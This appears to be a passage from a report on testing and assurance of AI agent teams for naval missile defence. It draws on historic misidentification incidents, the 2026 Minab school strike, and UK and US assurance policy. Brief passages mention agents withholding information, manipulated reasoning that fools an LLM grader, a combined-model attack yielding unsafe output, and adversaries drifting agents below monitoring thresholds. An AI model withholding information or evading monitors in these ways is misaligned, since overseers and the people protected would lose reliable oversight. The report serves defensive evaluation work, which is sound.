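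The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The USS Vincennes case is a reason for caution about that recommendation, because the crew had the aircraft's altitude wrong while the ship's computer had it right. In the Patriot case, operators accepted a wrong label from the computer. When the crew and the computer disagree, an officer can resolve the conflict only by seeing the evidence behind both versions in the time available.

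### What carries over to agents

The Vincennes's combat system and Patriot both ran conventional software rather than teams of modern AI agents, and people did much of the interpreting. Their failure rates therefore can't be used to estimate that of the invented task group, whose agents might answer differently each time and change after testing.

The failure sequences apply more readily to AI agents where they depend on how information moved. Aboard the Vincennes, the worst errors spread through spoken reports, and language-model agents also exchange sentences that the receiver has to interpret. An agent can repeat an unsupported label even though it does not feel fear, and experiments on agent teams have recorded members withholding information and ignoring one another's input. Unlike on a crowded voice circuit, software designers can require every message to include the track's position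 as well as its number, and every label to include the reading that produced it. In 1988, reporting the position would have exposed the wrong track immediately, because it was 110 miles away.

Patriot's lesson about the mix of targets applies to any classifier. If a navy tests its identification agent on recordings in which half the contacts are missiles, it cannot assume that the agent's warnings will be as reliable on a quiet watch, when almost no contacts are missiles.

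### AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school

American forces used AI on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran, mainly to choose targets for attack. This is different from defending ships, but the software also presented recommendations for people to approve. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources and prioritised targets. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Anthropic's language model Claude provided "an additional reasoning layer" within Maven, and Anduril's Lattice integrated sensor data. Public accounts do not establish whether these programs worked as a team of agents or as tools that people consulted separately.

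On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American cruise missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while a later UN fact-finding mission counted 157. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

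The Pentagon finished most of its investigation months ago but has held it back. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that officials would not release it before 3 November. The latest official findings are therefore known only through what officials told Bloomberg, which other outlets have summarised.

According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), American databases still listed the school site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that an order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had cut staff who worked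 on protecting civilians. Officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

The evidence about AI's part in the strike is uneven:

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Did American forces use AI in the campaign? | Yes. The head of Central Command confirmed it in March |
| Did Maven recommend this site? | Bloomberg reported that it did, but the Pentagon has published no finding |
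| Did Claude assess or rank this site? | Press accounts describe it ranking targets in general, without showing what it did here |
| Did software make the decision to strike? | No public evidence shows this, and Central Command says that people make such decisions |
| Did anyone check that the site was still military? | Members of Congress asked in March and had no public answer |

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command described AI tools that sift "vast amounts of data in seconds", and also quotes the questions from more than 120 House Democrats. Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, but the inquiry was still unpublished, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

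Former military officials blamed people instead of AI, because people had let the data go stale. Their account is compatible with a failure of decision support, because if it is right, the software passed on an old record without a warning that its users expected. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir denied that its job included maintaining the data or finding gaps in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had failed. Maven may well have met its specification, but the combined system of software and users is not fit for its use if users rely on a check that the developer never agreed to provide. The newspaper also cites a source who said that Palantir built tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

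Military Times also reports Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. This figure has little bearing on Minab, where the reported error was in a record of the building's use. Even an image classifier that recognised the building perfectly could have left that record uncorrected.

The pace of the campaign may matter more. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, enough to occupy seven people for the whole day. A commander would need that many reviewers if targets were generated as fast as forces struck them. In this campaign, much of the review could have taken place before the war began, so the pace of the strikes does not show that anyone skipped it.

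No public test report covers whether Maven, with or without Claude, could detect an outdated target record. A tester could have planted outdated records for known sites and counted how many the system or its users caught. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue more generally that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI has not kept up with its adoption. They note that the Pentagon requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that it increased the number of suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment.

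Congress has started to ask about such checks. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on the humanitarian effects of military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses warned on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. A week later, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported a letter from Democratic lawmakers who feared that putting adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty operations. These warnings and requests do not establish what the software did at Minab. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that legal judgement does not depend on whether AI contributed to the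 attack.

### Flight tests on the Starling satellites

Planned tests produce better records than accidents because engineers decide beforehand what to log. NASA launched its four small Starling satellites in 2023, partly to test software called Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy. The satellites measured the electrically charged upper atmosphere by receiving navigation signals that had passed through it. They shared information over radio links, and each chose which signals to observe next without ground controllers assigning the work.

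Engineers first tested the software on the ground, in simulation and on computers like those aboard the satellites, including simulated groups much larger than the four that flew. In orbit, the satellites exchanged information and adjusted their observations without step-by-step instructions. NASA describes this as the first fully distributed autonomous operation of several spacecraft. The flight is good evidence that agents can coordinate over real links with the limited computing power of a small satellite, which simulation alone could not establish.

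The satellites also risked only a lost measurement if they chose poorly. Nobody was trying to deceive them, and no officer had to act on their output within seconds. Four satellites have six links between them, giving 64 combinations of working and broken links, few enough to test on the ground. With ten satellites, ground tests could cover only a tiny share of the combinations. The flight therefore supports the method of coordination for a small cooperative group, but provides little evidence about whether such agents would give sound advice during an attack.

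A navy could borrow the approach by running its five agents on live data during ordinary patrols and logging their recommendations without showing them to the officer. Evaluators could then compare the recommendations with what the contacts turned out to be, and would know exactly how many recommendations the agents had made. The data would include many fishing boats and airliners but almost no missiles.

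### Failure rates and unnoticed errors

Accident records are most useful as a source of test scenarios that a designer would be unlikely to invent, such as a receiver left pointing at an airfield or a correction filed in the wrong database. Estimating a failure rate from these records also requires a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

Even when the number of mistaken engagements is known, the error rate depends on the denominator. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which would put the rate at around one in a million or lower. But Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. This last rate is the most relevant to an officer deciding whether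 to approve a shot, but it is based on only 11 engagements.

The public count of targets in the Iran campaign exceeds 13,000, but there is no complete public count of errors. Dividing the known errors by 13,000 would give a minimum error rate, because it assumes that every other target was correctly identified in the database. Investigators could get a better estimate by re-examining a random sample. However, as with test raids that show no errors, finding no mistakes in 300 targets would rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent, so up to about 130 targets could still have been wrongly identified.

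Records also over-represent errors that somebody had a reason to report. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the Vincennes fired, another American warship challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. The US Department of Defense inquiry mentions the incident because air traffic controllers in Dubai made a formal protest. An equally dangerous misidentification might not have been recorded if it had not led to a near miss.

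Missed objects are the hardest errors to find. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that radar never detected it and that loudspeakers had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. Nothing in the account suggests that AI was involved. The Army knows about this drone because it hit a building. If it had crashed into the sea, the defensive system's log would have contained no record of it.

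Investigators who know how a case ended can also give too much weight to ordinary behaviour. A captain who acknowledges a warning by raising a hand looks negligent after a disaster, but captains may do the same on hundreds of watches that end safely. To learn whether the habit is dangerous, a navy would have to record uneventful watches as carefully as accidents. The task group would therefore need to keep every message between the agents and a copy of what the officer's screen showed. Investigators could not recover the screen display from the Vincennes.

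## Official requirements and the assurance case

Before relying on the five agents, a navy has to decide how much evidence is enough. Official documents in Britain and the United States list what project teams should examine, but mostly let whoever accepts the risk decide what counts as sufficient. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can challenge it.

### Four documents compared

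The closest match to the task group is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to the ministry's own staff. The other three documents are American. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing, and an April 2024 framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office covers AI built into a larger system. The third is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

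| Document | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? | Interacting systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1, version 1.1 (November 2024) | Yes, for ministry staff, who may tailor it | Yes, including tools that develop courses of action | Staff must consider emergent effects and cascading failures |
| US testing guidebook (February 2025) | No, it advises government test teams | Yes, if the software uses machine learning | Emergent behaviour is one of the areas to test |
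| US integration framework (April 2024) | No, it is advice | Yes, as part of a larger system | Covers behaviour that testers cannot trace to one component |
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) | Yes, for the US armed forces | Only as part of a weapon system | Calls for analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour |

JSP 936 requires staff to demonstrate that a single AI system works across its whole operating envelope, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the envelope. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones. They must also analyse any differences between the test and operational environments.

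The requirements for interacting AI are weaker. Staff "should" understand how an AI system behaves alongside the systems it works with, and must "consider" emergent effects. A project team could arguably meet that duty with a paragraph in a risk register, because the directive prescribes no test of the systems working together. It also sets no scale of dependability. Staff must establish a level of confidence that matches how much users will rely on the system, and the risk owner judges whether the evidence is adequate.

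Teams that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the added risk. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but two projects can both comply while having very different amounts of evidence. The directive still prohibits teams from using AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk, and requires them to withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

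Another provision is that a relevant expert should make additional checks on AI output when it supports important or risky decisions. This would be hard to apply aboard ship A, where the watch officer has 40 seconds and no second expert. The navy would therefore have to do most of that checking through tests before the raid.

More detailed British guidance exists, but not all of it is public. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) stated that a second part would follow. *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a project with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists that part as an ethical risk assessment toolkit not available to the public. The UK Ministry of Defence still describes Part 1 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer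 responsible for compliance with its ethical principles.

The American guidebook explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input, and their configurations change quickly. Testers therefore cannot easily generalise from one test to another. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, adding formal methods to physical tests, and writing requirements that a practical test programme can check. However, it leaves to future releases the specific problems of testing generative AI, including the language-model agents that are hardest to test.

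Whether Directive 3000.09 would cover the task group's agents depends on how engineers connect them. The January 2023 version applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons may include software that tracks, identifies and ranks targets. If the agents feed the ship's fire-control computer directly, they are probably part of such a weapon. Testers would then have to try them against a realistic, adapting enemy, and test again if learning changed the agents' behaviour. If the agents only display text on a separate screen, they probably fall outside the directive, even though the officer could act on the same bad advice either way.

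The 2023 version may no longer be current. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report carried in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions and described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

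The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the version approved in April, which describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice moved towards monitoring, a navy could not reuse trials in which officers approved every shot, because officers who only monitor may miss different errors than officers who approve each shot.

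### Fewer independent testers and faster fielding

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had found shortcomings in the P-8A patrol aircraft, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and drop its contractors. In his memorandum, he described some of the office's work as redundant, not required by law and an obstacle to rapid deployment, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately.

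The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models has left less time for testing. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and that it took effect eight days later. If AI helps programmers produce new versions faster, testers will have more versions to assess.

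Thirty days is enough time for some tests. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent requires 299 raids without a failure, which would take 19 eight-hour days on one simulator with a live officer. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent in the same time, the navy would need ten simulators and ten crews.

There is a good case for speed when the existing equipment is dangerous. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS has saved about one pilot a year, so each year of delay would have meant more deaths. The armed services' own operational test agencies still run tests after the cut to the central office. More testers would also not solve every problem. The fault in Patriot's identification equipment was known but had not been repaired.

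The argument against the cuts is that developers and programme managers have the least incentive to look for faults that would delay their own system. Automated test software, which the Defense Innovation Unit has asked industry to supply, could replace some routine work, but it cannot show whether a tired officer notices a merged track. No public study shows whether the cuts have made any fielded AI system worse. Still, combining shorter deadlines with fewer independent evaluators is hard to justify for missile defence, where an error may be impossible to reverse, though it is easier to justify for a tool that summarises cargo movements.

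Britain is also trying to speed up defence procurement. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that faster buying alone does not address AI's particular characteristics. It recommends contracts suited to how AI works and a larger market of trusted suppliers and assurance providers.

### The assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether established methods could support official promises of rigorous testing, regardless of how much time testers had. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 test practices, counting only those that specified what was examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They also held about a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people who work in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military policy.

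For each method, the researchers identified what it takes for granted about the test article. They kept an assumption only if the method's description stated it or directly implied it, which left eight:

| Assumption | How the task group could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | "Hold fire" is routine for a distant drone but disastrous at the last chance to stop a missile |
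| Testers can specify the inputs | An agent queries an allied ship's database that no test included |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | A fourth ship joins with its own radar and agents |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small difference in an early message changes every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | After a month at sea, the agents' memories influence their advice |
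| The objective stays the same | Agents told to protect the supply ship gradually give priority to saving interceptors |
| Evidence about components carries over to the assembled system | Two agents assume different times of impact |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than the officer can check them |

They conclude that the properties of agents weaken all eight assumptions. The sixth is particularly hard to test, because a sensible change of priorities can look like a misunderstanding of the commander's intent. If the agents start saving interceptors after learning that a larger raid is coming, a tester who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether they are right to do so or have misunderstood the intent.

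The finding that agents violate all eight assumptions is less decisive than it may sound. For each assumption, the researchers recorded how a property of agents violates it. This method was designed to find weaknesses and could not measure how often they cause failures. The researchers ran no operational tests, and most of the literature they used was written before agents entered service. They chose interviewees through personal contacts. Their sources are public, so classified programmes may have already solved some of the problems. Older systems, including Patriot, also violate some of these assumptions.

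The eight assumptions are therefore most useful as a list of objections developers should be ready to answer. Richard and colleagues turn the first seven into ten narrower claims and review the methods that might support each. Some claims concern a single agent, such as whether it stays within a declared mission and whether testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps behind an acceptable answer. Others concern change, such as whether testers can distinguish drift from ordinary run-to-run variance, or teams, such as whether testers can trace a failure to its origin. The researchers did not assess the eighth assumption this way because it needs trials with operators.

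Many of the methods they review are immature. A language model can grade long trajectories cheaply, but research they cite found that changing an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, could raise the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend such graders for exploration and sorting cases, not for certification. Methods developed for self-driving cars also transfer imperfectly. A car's developers can define its operating envelope by weather, road type and speed, but an enemy at sea will look for conditions outside the envelope.

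### An assurance case for the task group

An assurance case consists of a claim about what must be true of the system, the evidence testers observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part for agents, since a navy can have plenty of test results without good grounds for applying them to a real raid.

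The developer might claim that the agents give sound advice during missile attacks, citing 299 independent simulated raids, each with one or two missiles, and no serious errors. These results provide no evidence about raids with ten missiles. If such raids made up a tenth of real attacks and the agents failed in all of them, the overall failure rate could be almost 11 per cent, even though testing had ruled out a failure rate above 1 per cent for the smaller raids. It is also hard to check whether the advice is "sound", because nobody can calculate the best answer for many joint decisions.

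A narrower claim can survive with the same number of raids:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the tested software, these three ships and no more than two hostile tracks on the display, at least 99 per cent of raids produce a usable recommendation within 20 seconds |
| Evidence | 299 independent simulated raids within those limits, all successful, and measurements at sea of how long messages take |
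| Argument | A system that failed more than 1 per cent of the time would pass all 299 raids less than 5 per cent of the time. The simulator uses the delays measured at sea, and the raids follow the mix that the navy expects |
| Objection | The agents produce the display, so it may show two tracks when three missiles are coming |

A recommendation is usable if the launcher is loaded, the interceptor can reach the track in time and the ship positions are no more than five seconds old. An ordinary program can check these conditions from the simulator's records, so nobody has to decide which recommendation would have been best.

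The objection limits what the claim can support. Testers could include raids in which three missiles appear as two tracks, and the agents could pass those tests by recommending a usable shot at each track. The third missile would still arrive unopposed, so the navy could lose a ship even if the claim were true. The navy needs a separate claim about how often the fusion agent merges missiles, with its own evidence from separate sensors. Until then, it has grounds to rely on the agents to prepare shots the ships can fire, but not to count the missiles.

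The navy could choose a different standard. JSP 936 lets teams argue that an AI system adds no more risk than the human process it replaces. If human staff produced a usable recommendation in time in 80 per cent of raids and the agents did so in 95 per cent, the agents would fall short of the claim in the table but still be a large improvement. The navy should choose between the two standards before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick whichever one the system passes.

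### Evidence that must come from service

Even a good assurance case describes the agents as they were during testing, but their memories keep changing their behaviour afterwards. Wiping the memory before every watch would restore the tested state, but each new officer would lose the accumulated picture the agents were bought to provide.

Richard and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, keeping a frozen copy of the system with the model, configuration and memory it had when the navy approved it. The navy periodically replays real inputs to the frozen copy and to the agents in service, then compares their answers. Suppose it replays 200 contacts. Two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 12 of them, which gives an estimate of ordinary variation. The agents in service disagree with the frozen copy on 30. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance, so the agents in service have probably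 changed since approval.

The comparison doesn't show which version is better. The agents at sea may have learned to recognise a local fishing fleet correctly, or to ignore small craft that could be dangerous. Someone has to check the 30 contacts against independent records. The navy also has to be able to run the old model, which may not be possible if a supplier hosts the model and later withdraws it.

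A fixed copy is useful because monitors that keep updating their baseline can miss slow change. Suppose a monitor compares each month with the one before and raises an alarm at a change of 5 percentage points. If the agents' rate of "hold fire" recommendations rises by 2 points a month, it will be 24 points higher after a year without triggering an alarm. A comparison with the original system would trigger one in the third month.

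Once testers find a change, they can look for its cause by altering only the agents' memory. They might replay a raid with the full memory, with no memory and with one suspect note removed. If the agents ignore a contact only when they have the note about fishing boats, the note is probably responsible. Testers need a record of each note's source and date to do this. Richard and colleagues report that operators rarely keep such records.

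Correcting the note may not be enough, because the threat-ranking agent may have summarised it for the orchestrator, which may have stored its own version. Deleting the original would leave both copies in use. Testers can plant a false note, correct it, and measure how long the agents take to stop acting on it. If they take two minutes, a correction made when a missile appears will come too late, because the missile arrives in 100 seconds.

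### Expiry dates and new agents

Richard and colleagues propose giving every remaining uncertainty an owner and a condition under which the evidence expires. The task group's assurance case might expire after 90 days, after any change of model, or when the agents differ too much from the frozen copy. A named officer would then have to renew the case or withdraw the agents. JSP 936 already requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and new tests after updates, but does not require an expiry date.

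If the assurance case expires during a voyage, the officer must either work without the agents or use them without current evidence. Working without them is safe only if the crew can do the job by other means, and JSP 936 describes training in such fallback methods as essential. The navy would need to practise these methods regularly, since crews who use the agents every day will probably get worse at working without them.

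American regulators can approve a plan for limited changes to a medical device in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass, so that every small change does not need a full review. A navy could use the same approach for a new radar message format, but replacing the identification agent's language model would probably be too large a change.

Adding an agent should also reopen the assurance case, even if it has passed its own tests. Adding a sixth agent to a group of five creates five new pairs and ten new groups of three, none of which earlier tests covered. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, so its percentages do not apply to one, but it shows that approving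 models separately can miss a fault in their combination.

The time needed for renewal depends heavily on the claim. Repeating 299 simulated raids takes about eight hours on one simulator, or 33 hours a year if the case expires every 90 days. With a live officer, each raid takes half an hour, which raises the total to about 600 hours a year. These figures exclude monitoring, storage and the investigation of alarms. A navy can therefore renew the narrow claim about usable recommendations often, but it may have to renew claims about officers less often or pool results from several crews.

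Richard and colleagues identify the main unresolved issue as how much change should trigger a new test, a return to the old version or permanent withdrawal, but they offer no numbers. If the navy compares the agents with the frozen copy every week, using a threshold that chance alone would cross 5 per cent of the time, it should expect two or three false alarms a year, and crews may learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real change. The navy must also keep the threshold secret, because an enemy who knew it could feed the agents misleading contacts that changed their behaviour slowly enough to avoid an alarm.
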